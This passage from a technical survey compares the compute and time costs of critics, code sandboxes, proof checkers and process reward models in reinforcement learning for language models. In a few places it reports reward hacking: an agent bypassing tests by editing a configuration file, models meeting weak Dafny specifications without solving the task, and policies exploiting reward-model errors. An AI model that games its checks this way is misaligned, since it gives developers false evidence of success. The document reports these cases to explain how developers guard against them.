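VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many steps. A full-size critic raises the operations per step from 10PT to 18PT, so at equal batch sizes VAPO would use about 8% more operations in total than DAPO. If generation took three quarters of a DAPO step, the critic would make each step about a quarter longer, and VAPO would reach DAPO's score in about 75% of the time. The comparison is rough because DAPO also uses compute on groups it then discards.

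### Single-rollout training for agents

Group sampling has another disadvantage when generation and training overlap. GRPO cannot compute an advantage until every rollout in a group has finished, so short episodes wait for the longest one while training continues to update the policy. In Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), the policy attempts each prompt once, and the attempt is ready for training as soon as it finishes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested SAO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, using batches of 128, a size at which a critic did well in the terminal experiments.

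| Benchmark | Standard GRPO | GRPO with SAO's clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with Python | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| IMOAnswerBench, with Python | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Much of SAO's lead over standard GRPO came from stricter clipping, which ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the policy generated them. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but GRPO with the stricter clipping did not. Comparing the last two columns is therefore a fairer test of the critic, and they differ by about 3 to 4 points. This gap appeared only after roughly 400 steps, so a short experiment might miss the critic's benefit.

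SAO uses more compute on its critic than ordinary PPO does. It trains the critic twice on every batch so that the critic can keep up with the policy. Hou and colleagues found that training it only once per batch lowered BeyondAIME accuracy from 74.8% to 69.8%. With a full-size critic, one prediction pass and two updates take 14PT. The true figure is slightly lower because SAO freezes the critic's attention layers, which also made its training more stable. SAO saves 2PT elsewhere by reusing the token probabilities recorded during generation. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

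Single-rollout training also works where it is impossible to score a group of responses to the same prompt. A deployed assistant, for example, usually gets one reaction to each request and cannot ask the user to judge eight alternatives. Hou and colleagues simulated this setting with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. SAO recovered from each change faster than a method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference.

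SAO's pretrained critic is not public. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the retailer JD.com reproduced the method without pretraining the critic, using 4-billion-parameter policies and batches of 128. On single-turn mathematics, the version with an untrained critic was 9.9 points behind GRPO after 100 steps and 1.7 points behind after 500. On multi-turn problems where the policy could call a Python interpreter, it started 6.0 points behind and finished 1.4 points ahead.

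This seems to conflict with *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, in which PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 led on mathematics at batches of both 64 and 256. Pretraining the critic probably explains much of the difference, although the models and rollout lengths also differed. When policy training began in JD.com's runs, the critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Pretraining in the Scale AI experiments took only 3,200 rollouts and about half a GPU-hour for mathematics, so the extra compute is easy to justify.

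Bai and colleagues also found a way to avoid pretraining the critic separately. They first train the policy on groups of eight rollouts with GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same problem. They switch to single rollouts once the critic can rank those attempts reliably, or after 150 steps at the latest. After 500 steps, this method averaged 67.0% on mathematics and 64.6% with the interpreter, compared with 63.6% and 61.8% for GRPO. It still uses a critic from the first step, so it avoids the separate pretraining but none of the recurring compute.

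Some improvements to the critic add almost no compute. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, so it could not predict 1.5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also stopped rescaling advantages to a standard size in every batch, because the rescaling magnified small errors once the policy was solving nearly every problem. With these changes, PPO-style training matched or beat a group baseline with the same number of rollouts, on models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues note that this comparison does not count the critic's extra compute and memory.

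### A critic that writes out its reasoning

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) takes the opposite approach and uses far more compute for each prediction. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an ordinary critic has too little computation because it must judge a partial solution in a single forward pass. GenAC's critic is a language model that first writes an analysis of about 300 tokens, then scores the policy's chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a strong model may be much more likely than a weak one to succeed from the same partial solution.

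To test the argument, Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy. Ordinary critics made similar errors at every size, while generative critics were more accurate and improved as they grew. If an ordinary critic with 0.6 billion parameters predicts about as well as one with 8 billion, a developer could cut the critic's compute in the running example from 8PT to 0.6PT. However, this test used a fixed policy, and in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* a single small critic guided a changing policy less well than a full-size critic did.

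GenAC takes so much compute because its critic writes a new 300-token analysis after nearly every segment of a solution, and each segment is only about 120 tokens long. For every token the policy writes, the critic reads 1 token and writes another 300/120 = 2.5. It therefore processes 3.5 times as many tokens as the policy produced. Generating and training on them takes 8PT × 3.5 = 28PT, which is 2.8 times the 10PT of an entire GRPO step. The full GenAC step takes 38PT, or 3.8 times as much as GRPO and 2.1 times as much as PPO.

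The critic could need more compute than calculated. The calculation assumes that it processes the policy's text only once, although it judges about 33 partial versions of a 4,000-token solution. Software that trained on each version separately would process more than 75,000 tokens per rollout instead of 14,000. The critic also has to write its analyses token by token. At the policy's speed, this alone would add about 950 seconds to the running example, compared with 380 seconds for generating the rollouts.

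GenAC's extra compute produced a modest improvement. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 1,024 rollouts per step for 200 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. GenAC averaged 51.9% in a single run. Over three runs each, GRPO averaged 50.0% and PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic averaged 50.9%. The best PPO run reached 51.2%. Most of GenAC's gain over GRPO came from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, with almost none on MATH-500 or AIME 2025.

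All the methods trained for the same number of steps, but GenAC used about 4.5 times as many operations as GRPO, including those used to prepare its critic. Shan and colleagues point out that GenAC's lead was still growing late in training, when the other methods were improving more slowly. They did not test whether GRPO could have closed the gap by using larger batches to match GenAC's compute.

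Unlike a bare number, a written analysis gives developers an explanation to read, which could help them notice when a critic is rewarding the wrong thing. In one example, the critic scored a correct partial solution 6 out of 10, then lowered the score to 1 when the policy wrongly discarded a valid answer, and its analysis identified the mistake. However, the critic's training rewards only accurate predictions and a readable score format, not faithful explanations.

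Shan and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the critic's compute. The critic can score each solution at fewer points, or score it at every point but train on only some of its analyses. The table applies both to the running example. Its last column shows how many rollouts a critic must save before the total number of operations falls below GRPO's.

| Critic for an 8-billion-parameter policy | Added to a 10PT step | Rollouts it must save to break even |
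|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one update per batch | 8PT | 44% |
| Ordinary, two updates per batch (SAO) | 14PT | 58% |
| GenAC, 33 scores per rollout | 28PT | 74% |
| GenAC, 33 scores, training on one | 13PT | 57% |
| GenAC, 5 scores per rollout | 11PT | 52% |

The versions of GenAC that use less compute were calculated, not run, so it is unclear how much accuracy they would lose. An ordinary critic has to save fewer rollouts to break even on time than on operations. A critic that takes up 20% of a PPO step's time makes up for it once it saves 20% of the rollouts, provided the developer has the 128 GB of memory to hold it.

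## Checking by program with proof checkers and code sandboxes

A programmatic verifier is code that checks an output. It usually runs on CPUs and adds almost no GPU work, whereas critics and reward models add GPU work to every step. A verifier can still delay training, because the policy cannot learn from a rollout until the check finishes, and a slow check can take longer than generating the rollout.

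### From answer matching to proof checking

Answer matching takes the least compute of any kind of check. A short program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, this took less than 0.1 seconds per step.

Some checkers simulate the solution instead of comparing it with a reference. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write plans for puzzles and logistics problems. A program called VAL stepped through each plan to check whether it reached the goal. Each check took little compute, but an RL epoch took roughly five times as long as a supervised one because the model had to write three plans for every problem. However, the RL stage did not need reference plans, which a conventional planner would otherwise have had to compute in advance.

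Unit tests run the policy's program on a set of inputs. A faulty program may never stop, so developers set a time limit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the limit at three times the run time of a reference solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. If all 1,024 programs in the running example ran for 10 seconds, testing them would take nearly three hours on one processor. It would take 80 seconds on 128 processors and 10 seconds on 1,024, but the total processor time would be the same.

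In software engineering tasks, the policy works inside a copy of a code repository with all its dependencies installed. Each rollout therefore occupies its own isolated environment, or sandbox, from start to finish, not just while the tests run.

Formal proof checking can use the most GPU compute. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Lean itself runs on CPUs, but if the policy writes ordinary mathematics, another system has to translate its answer into Lean's language and find a proof.

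### Proving the majority answer in JURY-RL

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train policies on mathematics problems without reference answers. At each step, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, for a total of 1,024 rollouts, as in the running example. To save time, the system tried to prove only the most common answer to each problem. If it found a proof, solutions with that answer received a reward of 1 and the others received 0.

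The check has four stages:

1. A 32-billion-parameter language model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement, with up to eight attempts.
2. A second 32-billion-parameter model compares the translations with the original and selects one that it judges faithful.
3. A third 32-billion-parameter model writes up to 16 proofs of the selected statement.
4. Lean checks the proofs, and the search stops at the first valid one.

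Only Lean is a programmatic verifier. The weights of the three language models take up 192 GB, compared with 144 GB for a 72-billion-parameter judge. The proofs averaged 5,858 tokens in a test on 500 problems. At that length, one proof attempt for each of the 128 problems would add about 1.5PT to the running example, and 16 attempts per problem would add 23PT, more than twice the rest of the step. Translating the problems and checking the translations would add more.

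Chen and colleagues timed the method with a 7-billion-parameter policy. A step that checked answers by matching them to known ones took about 100 seconds. The Lean pipeline added about 200 seconds when all the answers were new, so checking took two thirds of the step. A 72-billion-parameter judge added about 80 seconds to check the same 128 answers. The overhead would be a smaller share of a longer step, such as the running example, which takes about 820 seconds on eight A100 GPUs without a critic. Another 200 seconds would lengthen that step by about a quarter.

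The overhead shrinks during training because the system stores every result and reuses it when a problem comes up again with the same majority answer. With 7,500 training problems, each one comes up about every 59 steps. The first pass through the problems gets no benefit. If 80% of the majority answers in each of the next five passes already had stored results, the overhead would average about 67 seconds per step over the whole run.

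The search should also get shorter as the policy improves. It stops early when it succeeds but uses all 16 attempts when it fails, so wrong answers take the most compute to check. In one run, the pipeline verified 53% of the majority answers at the start and 70.7% by step 400.

The table compares the resulting policies. The last two columns average the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

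| Source of reward | Time added to a 100 s step | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Five mathematics benchmarks | All nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | – | – | – | 48.4% | 43.9% |
| Lean pipeline (JURY-RL) | 200 s at first | 84.5% | 88.0% | 46.9% | 43.9% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 80 s | 75.9% | 96.1% | 43.8% | 41.6% |
| Majority answer, unchecked | – | – | – | 43.1% | 41.4% |

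Lean does not accept invalid proofs, but 15.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were wrong, mainly because some formal statements did not match the original problems. The judge accepted more wrong answers, and the policy trained with it scored 2.3 points lower across the nine benchmarks. For two smaller policies, the gaps were 1.0 and 1.4 points.

These results do not show the exact benefit of the extra 120 seconds. The judge's 80 seconds cover only the majority answers, but the judge that trained the policies in the table scored every rollout, which takes eight times as many verdicts. JURY-RL also has a rule for answers it cannot prove, which gives the majority answer a slightly negative reward and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. If four of eight solutions give the majority answer, three agree on another answer and one stands alone, their rewards are about −0.003,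 0.086 and −0.248 respectively. Across the three policies, this rule raised the average score by 1.3 points compared with giving no reward when the proof failed. Rewarding the unproved majority answer was much worse and reduced the 7-billion-parameter policy's average from 43.9% to 34.2%.

Much of the proof search may be unnecessary. Cutting the number of proof attempts from 16 to one reduced the share of right answers the pipeline accepted from nearly 90% to about 30%, but the policy ended with similar accuracy on held-out problems. About 85% of the accepted answers were right in both cases, which seems to have mattered more than how many were accepted.

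When reference answers exist, matching them works at least as well as the Lean pipeline and takes almost no time, so the pipeline is worthwhile mainly for problems without known answers. Many of those would be hard, and hard problems are also harder to translate into Lean. The first model produced a valid formal statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems, but for only 74% of Putnam competition problems and 67% of AIME 2025 problems.

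### How much time software environments take

For coding agents, preparing the environment and running the tests both add time to each rollout. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared standard containers, which package a task's files and software together, with lighter isolated directories. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) timed 3,699 rollouts of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The table gives average seconds per rollout.

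| Experiment | Preparing the environment | Agent at work | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, containers, 7-billion-parameter policy | 91 | 264 | 16 |
| Yuan and colleagues, light directories, same policy size | 24 | 228 | 11 |
| Du and colleagues | 26 | 841 | 36 |

Preparation took about a quarter of the time in the container experiment, where the agent could work for at most 300 seconds, but only 3% in the longer rollouts. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that start-up can take up most of a short rollout, while delays at each action add up over a long one. The terminal-agent runs in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, for example, used 2.6 seconds of sandbox time per turn.

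The median test run in LEGO-RL took 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 928 seconds. At that rate, about ten rollouts in a batch of 1,024 would need more than 15 minutes of testing, and a system that waited for every result would be idle for most of that time.

In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this delay holds up training when it overlaps with generation. They describe a sandbox service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Whenever the trainer waited for data, they identified the rollout that ended the wait and what it had been doing. Running the tests accounted for 8–11% of the training step with one test suite and 38% with two. Obtaining a fresh sandbox for the tests accounted for another 4.5–6.8%.

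The processors themselves cost little by comparison. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, depending on whether they divide the cost of a shared machine by processor use or by memory. Each sandbox usually reserved two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. If a virtual processor rents for 5 cents an hour, such a sandbox would cost about 3 to 6 cents for a 920-second rollout, or roughly $30 to $60 for 1,024 rollouts.

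The table below applies these measurements to a step with 1,024 rollouts, assuming that training waits for every check. The sandbox row shows only the time for the tests, because agent rollouts are usually much longer than the 4,000 tokens in the running example.

| Check | GPU operations added to a 10PT step | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | almost none | about 0.1 s |
| Unit tests with a 10-second limit | almost none | up to 10 s with 1,024 processors, or 80 s with 128 |
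| Repository tests in sandboxes | almost none | more than 15 minutes for the slowest |
| Lean proofs of 128 majority answers | 1.5–23PT, plus translation | about 200 s at first |

### DeepSeek's sandbox platform

DeepSeek built a platform called DSec (DeepSeek Elastic Compute) to run agents and tests. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one DSec cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Researchers can choose among four levels of isolation by changing one parameter.

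| Type of sandbox | How it works | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs a single call in a container that is already waiting | No start-up delay |
| Container | Has its own files and processes but shares the host's operating-system kernel | Runs standard Docker images |
| MicroVM | Runs a small virtual machine | Stronger isolation, with many on each host |
| Full virtual machine | Emulates a complete computer | Runs any operating system |

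Much of DSec's design reduces the time and memory that sandboxes need. Container images can be large, so DSec keeps them in shared storage and fetches each block only when a sandbox reads it. It also avoids keeping duplicate file data in memory and reclaims unused memory, so each host can allocate more memory to its sandboxes than it physically has. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) also describes how the platform gives urgent tasks processor priority when a host is oversubscribed.

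Oversubscription can save a lot of capacity because sandboxes sit idle while the model generates the next action. In traces from two groups of Amazon's runs, they were idle for 74–91% of their lifetime. A separate sample used only 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory it had reserved. Amazon's service nevertheless reserves the full amount for every sandbox, which is simpler than oversubscribing.

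DSec also saves work when a more urgent job takes over the GPUs during a rollout. It keeps the sandboxes and a log of every command and its result. When training resumes, it replays the stored results instead of running the commands again, which is faster and avoids errors from commands that are unsafe to run twice.

### Reducing the wait for sandboxes and tests

Letting training continue while slow rollouts finish avoids the longest delays. In 7.5 hours, Du and colleagues completed three steps when training waited for every rollout and seven steps when it did not. The second run also had faster hardware for the updates, and after correcting for that, they estimate 1.9 hours per step with waiting and 1.0 without.

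Storing environments near the processors also saves time. Yan and colleagues found that creating a sandbox took 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. They also found that starting the sandboxes for tests in advance reduced the usual wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but raised the reserved processor time to about 2.5 times its previous level. Training was not clearly faster after the first step, probably because much of the original wait had overlapped with other work.

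A sandbox can be reused if the software restores its original state. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, only 8 of 64,199 checks needed a new sandbox instead. On another set of tasks, 23.7% of checks needed a new one, because the tests had often changed compiled files.

Time limits prevent one stuck process from blocking the rest, but a limit that is too short discards good data. When Yan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds for a sandbox to start, including the image download, 9 of 280 tasks ended without a verdict. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a system that limits code execution to 10 seconds and retries up to five times if the sandbox server fails. If the server still doesn't respond, the program gets a reward of 0. This has no effect on learning if the server fails for the whole group, but if it fails for only one program, the policy is penalised for a server fault.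 Du and colleagues instead excluded rollouts that ended in infrastructure failures. This kept the failures from affecting the reward but wasted the compute used for 2.4–7.1% of their rollouts.

Running tests on the training machines avoids the need for separate hardware, but it can distort rewards that depend on speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that other workloads on the same machines changed the measured run times and reduced how often the tests returned usable results.

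### Predicting the reward before a rollout ends

Another way to save time is to stop a rollout early and predict whether it would have passed. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter coding agent stopped after 40 turns, and a language model judged its unfinished work using a rubric. The rubric was a list of weighted criteria written for that task, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code and tested its changes. The scores only had to compare attempts at the same task correctly, because subtracting their average score removes any error they share.

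Rollouts with the early reward used 52.7% fewer tokens than full rollouts with tests, even counting the judge's tokens. They averaged 37 turns instead of 60, and the system discarded 9.9% of groups as uninformative instead of 34.3%. The resulting policy solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for full rollouts. In a third version, each rollout ran to the end and received its test result, but the policy trained only on the first 40 turns. That policy solved 49.8%, so the shorter training text alone does not explain the improvement.

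The judge nevertheless predicted the test results poorly. When one attempt passed and another failed, it ranked them correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest it may reward useful behaviour that the final tests miss. Each policy had only 250 training tasks, and the version trained with tests stopped improving early, so the more detailed scores may matter less with more data.

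The token savings do not account for the work of preparing the rubrics. Yao and colleagues first collected and tested completed rollouts, then had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria that separated successes from failures. Like the frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic*, the method uses tests to prepare the reward but not during the later run.

### Preparing tasks and the price of weak tests

Finding suitable tasks can take more compute than training on them. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate coding tasks. Basic filters and trial runs of the environments and tests left 21,681. A 27-billion-parameter model then attempted each remaining task four times, and the team kept the 2,699 that it solved one to three times. These attempts took about 87,000 rollouts, while a training run of three passes with eight rollouts per task took about 65,000. The team reused the selected tasks in runs with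 three agent programs. The screening was worthwhile, because a policy trained on a random sample of unscreened tasks, most of which were too hard or too easy, did not improve.

Basic checks of the tests take much less compute. Before training, Amazon's system confirms that a known solution passes and an empty one fails. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or at most about 380 sandbox-hours for 2,699 tasks. The check found two tasks in SWE-bench Verified that an agent could pass without changing anything, but it would not catch every exploit. One of Amazon's earlier agents learned to bypass the tests by editing a configuration file, so the system now excludes such files from the submitted solution.

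The sandbox can also produce wrong rewards, even when the tests are sound. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) traces many training failures to the sandboxes, including incorrect settings that made some verifiers return the wrong result. At Amazon, the verdicts on 15 of 500 reference solutions changed under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access.

A proof checker is also useful only if the statement it checks captures the intended problem. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its formal specification. The specifications already existed, so Tan needed no other language models, unlike in JURY-RL. The share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but many specifications were too weak, and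 the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem. After removing the weak tasks and letting the model revise its programs using the verifier's messages, Tan measured a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%.

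## Rewarding each reasoning step in Math-Shepherd and PRIME

Under GRPO, every token in a solution gets the same advantage. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step, so it can reward sound steps in a solution that reaches the wrong answer and penalise a mistake in one that happens to reach the right answer.

With step rewards, a person or a program has to label individual steps to train the PRM, the PRM has to score every rollout during RL, and the developer may have to keep updating the PRM as the policy changes. Scoring usually takes the least compute of the three. A PRM can process a finished rollout in one pass and output a score at the end of each step, so a full-size PRM adds 2PT to the running example, the same as an ordinary reward model.

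Human labels are slow to collect. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had people mark each step of a mathematics solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also made progress, and all other steps were negative. In the later phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step so that they didn't spend time on reasoning that followed from an error. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels. At 30 seconds per label, it would take roughly 6,700 hours to produce.

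### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a language model called a completer. The completer starts from the end of a step and finishes the solution eight times, and a program compares each answer with the known one. The step gets the label "has potential" if at least one answer is right, and "no potential" otherwise.

If a solution has ten steps of equal length, the completer's continuation after the first step is 90% as long as the full solution, its continuation after the second is 80% as long, and so on. One continuation per step adds up to the length of 4.5 full solutions, so eight per step add up to 36. In general, generating K continuations after each of n equal steps produces as much text as K(n − 1)/2 full solutions.

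Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using a 7-billion-parameter completer. If each label set took as much generation as 36 solutions, labelling would take 12 times as many operations as training a PRM of the same size on the labels once. At 512 tokens per solution, the maximum length in training, labelling would take about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a third of what the running example uses in 1,000 steps at 10PT per step. Labelling the same number of 4,000-token rollouts with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 31,000PT, or three times as much as those 1,000 steps.

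Using more continuations can make the labels less accurate. On 160 steps that people had also labelled, the automatic labels were 86% accurate with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, and less accurate with more continuations. If a model has a 20% chance of recovering from a mistake, a wrong step is labelled correct 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% of the time with eight. Labelling each step with the proportion of continuations that reach the right answer avoids this problem, but Wang, Li and colleagues found that a PRM trained on these proportions performed about the same.

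Math-Shepherd then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, rewarding them with either one learned score per solution or one per step. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| One score per solution | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| One score per step | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

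Step scores added 0.8 to 2.4 points over a learned outcome reward model. The comparison didn't include a program that checks the answer. Such a program makes fewer mistakes than a learned model and takes almost no compute, so the advantage over it could be smaller.

The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before RL, using the PRM to choose among 256 Mistral solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After RL, the PRM reached 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the stronger policy. Labelling ten new batches of the running example's rollouts to update the PRM would take 720PT, as much compute as 72 ordinary training steps.

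### VinePPO samples continuations during training

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used the same kind of sampling inside every RL step, in place of PPO's critic. A critic also predicts success at each step, but VinePPO estimates it by having the current policy finish the solution several times and averaging the rewards:

advantage of a step = (average reward after the step) − (average reward before it)

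In one example, the policy had to find the vertex of a parabola. Its solution had eight steps, and only the two that completed the square had advantages above zero, at 0.2 and 0.5. The other six did not change the chance of success, so VinePPO left them out of the update.

The estimates always reflect the current policy, so they need no retraining. Removing the critic also frees 112 GB of model state for a 7-billion-parameter policy. But the policy has to generate new continuations for every batch, and VinePPO does not train on them. In the running example, eight continuations after each of ten steps would add 72PT, nine times as much as a full-size critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations by default, which would add 81PT.

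Ten steps may also be too few for a 4,000-token solution, because VinePPO splits steps longer than 100 characters where it can. With 40 steps of 100 tokens each, eight continuations per step would add 312PT.

VinePPO took longer per step but needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy.

| | 1.1-billion-parameter policy, 4 A100 GPUs | 7-billion-parameter policy, 8 H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per step | 80 | 312 |
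| VinePPO, seconds per step | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

These figures are consistent for the larger policy. For the smaller one, a ninth as many steps, each taking 4.75 times as long, would make training about 1.9 times as fast, not 3.0, so the saving is uncertain.

The larger policy's steps took only 1.9 times as long, a smaller increase than the operation count would predict. One reason is that GPUs work efficiently when generating many continuations at once. PPO's steps also took longer than in the running example's simplest setup because they included two training passes over each batch and used a reference model. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so we can infer little from these timings about long reasoning traces.

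Better estimates seem to explain the faster learning. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per step to measure the true chance of success. For most of training, PPO's critic was barely better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps, while VinePPO usually found it. Increasing VinePPO's continuations per step from one to three to nine raised accuracy and reduced total training time. A critic with more careful pretraining, like VAPO's, might have narrowed the gap.

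### PRIME learns step rewards from final answers

Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards (PRIME) needs neither step labels nor continuations. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use a second language model as the PRM and compare the probabilities it gives each token with those of a reference model:

reward of token t = β log( PRM's probability of token t / reference model's probability of token t )

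Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the constant β sets the scale of the reward. If β is 0.05 and the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.3, the reward is about 0.035. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is about −0.069.

Training uses only the sum of these rewards over the whole solution. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, and training moves this prediction towards the answer checker's result. The PRM therefore learns to give correct solutions a higher probability than the reference model does. Each term of the sum then serves as the reward for one token. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

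At each RL step, the policy generates several rollouts per prompt and a program checks their answers. The PRM and the reference model process the rollouts, and the PRM is updated using the results of the checks. Each token's advantage is the solution's outcome reward plus the PRM's rewards from that token onward, with both measured relative to the other rollouts, as in RLOO.

In the running example, the PRM adds 2PT for scoring and 6PT for its update, and the reference model adds 2PT, for a total of 20PT per step. Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards when they replaced the reference model's probabilities with the policy's old log-probabilities, which the step already computes. This lowers the total to 18PT, the same as PPO with a full-size critic.

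With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy, a PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO with an answer checker alone. That is a 28% increase, although the paper's text gives 24%. The PRM accounted for 151 seconds of the step, almost as long as the policy update. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, so it needed about half as much time. It used only 20% fewer operations, because each step takes 20PT operations, compared with 10PT for the baseline.

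Accuracy on held-out problems also improved. After 240 steps, the average over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 41.0% for RLOO with PRIME and 36.9% for RLOO alone. Adding PRIME raised the average by 1.7 points with GRPO and 3.6 points with PPO. When the same PRM was used only as a baseline, as a critic is, the average was 36.6%, compared with 35.8% for PPO's ordinary critic.

Updating the PRM during the run was essential. When Cui and colleagues froze a specially trained PRM, its accuracy fell as the policy changed, whereas PRMs they kept training became more accurate. A PRM that began as a copy of the starting policy also worked better than one trained beforehand on 500,000 examples, so PRIME can skip the separate reward-model stage. The updates may also explain why the PRM's size mattered little. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave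 average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. If a PRM with three sevenths of the policy's parameters works as well as a full-size one, scoring with it and updating it would take 3.4PT instead of 8PT.

PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO. On a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, 96 steps took 1.22 hours with PRIME and 13.94 hours with VinePPO, and the final accuracies were 18.8% and 18.4%, respectively.

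The savings are less clear for long outputs. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using the settings of an earlier project, DeepScaleR, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. They estimate that PRIME made each step only 18% longer, because generation took up more of the time. PRIME matched DeepScaleR's training accuracy in 330 steps instead of 1,040, but it still used 447 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 600 for DeepScaleR. PRIME therefore used 2.3 times as many GPU-hours per step. An 18% overhead can't explain that difference, so the two setups probably differed in other ways.

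### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, gives the reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Like other learned reward models, PRMs also need retraining and are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the model's errors. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that PRMs were good at ranking finished responses, but that their benefits in large-scale RL were limited compared with the extra compute they required.

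How much extra compute depends on the method. The table gives the additions to a 10PT step in the running example.

| Source of step rewards | Added in each step | Added model state | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen full-size PRM | 2PT | 16 GB | about 31,000PT for 440,000 labelled rollouts |
| VinePPO, eight continuations after each of ten steps | 72PT | none | none |
| PRIME with a reference model | 10PT | 144 GB | none |
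| PRIME with the policy's old log-probabilities | 8PT | 128 GB | none |

DeepSeek's objection is convincing for methods that sample continuations, especially with R1's long outputs. It is weaker for PRIME, which Cui and colleagues developed at about the same time. PRIME requires the same passes as a critic, and a full-size critic would have added roughly $50,000 to R1-Zero's $202,000 cost. If PRIME had also cut the number of training steps by 60%, R1-Zero would have cost about half what it did.

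There is little evidence that such a saving would hold at R1's scale. The largest policy in Cui and colleagues' experiments had 32 billion parameters. When they started RL directly from a base model, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps.

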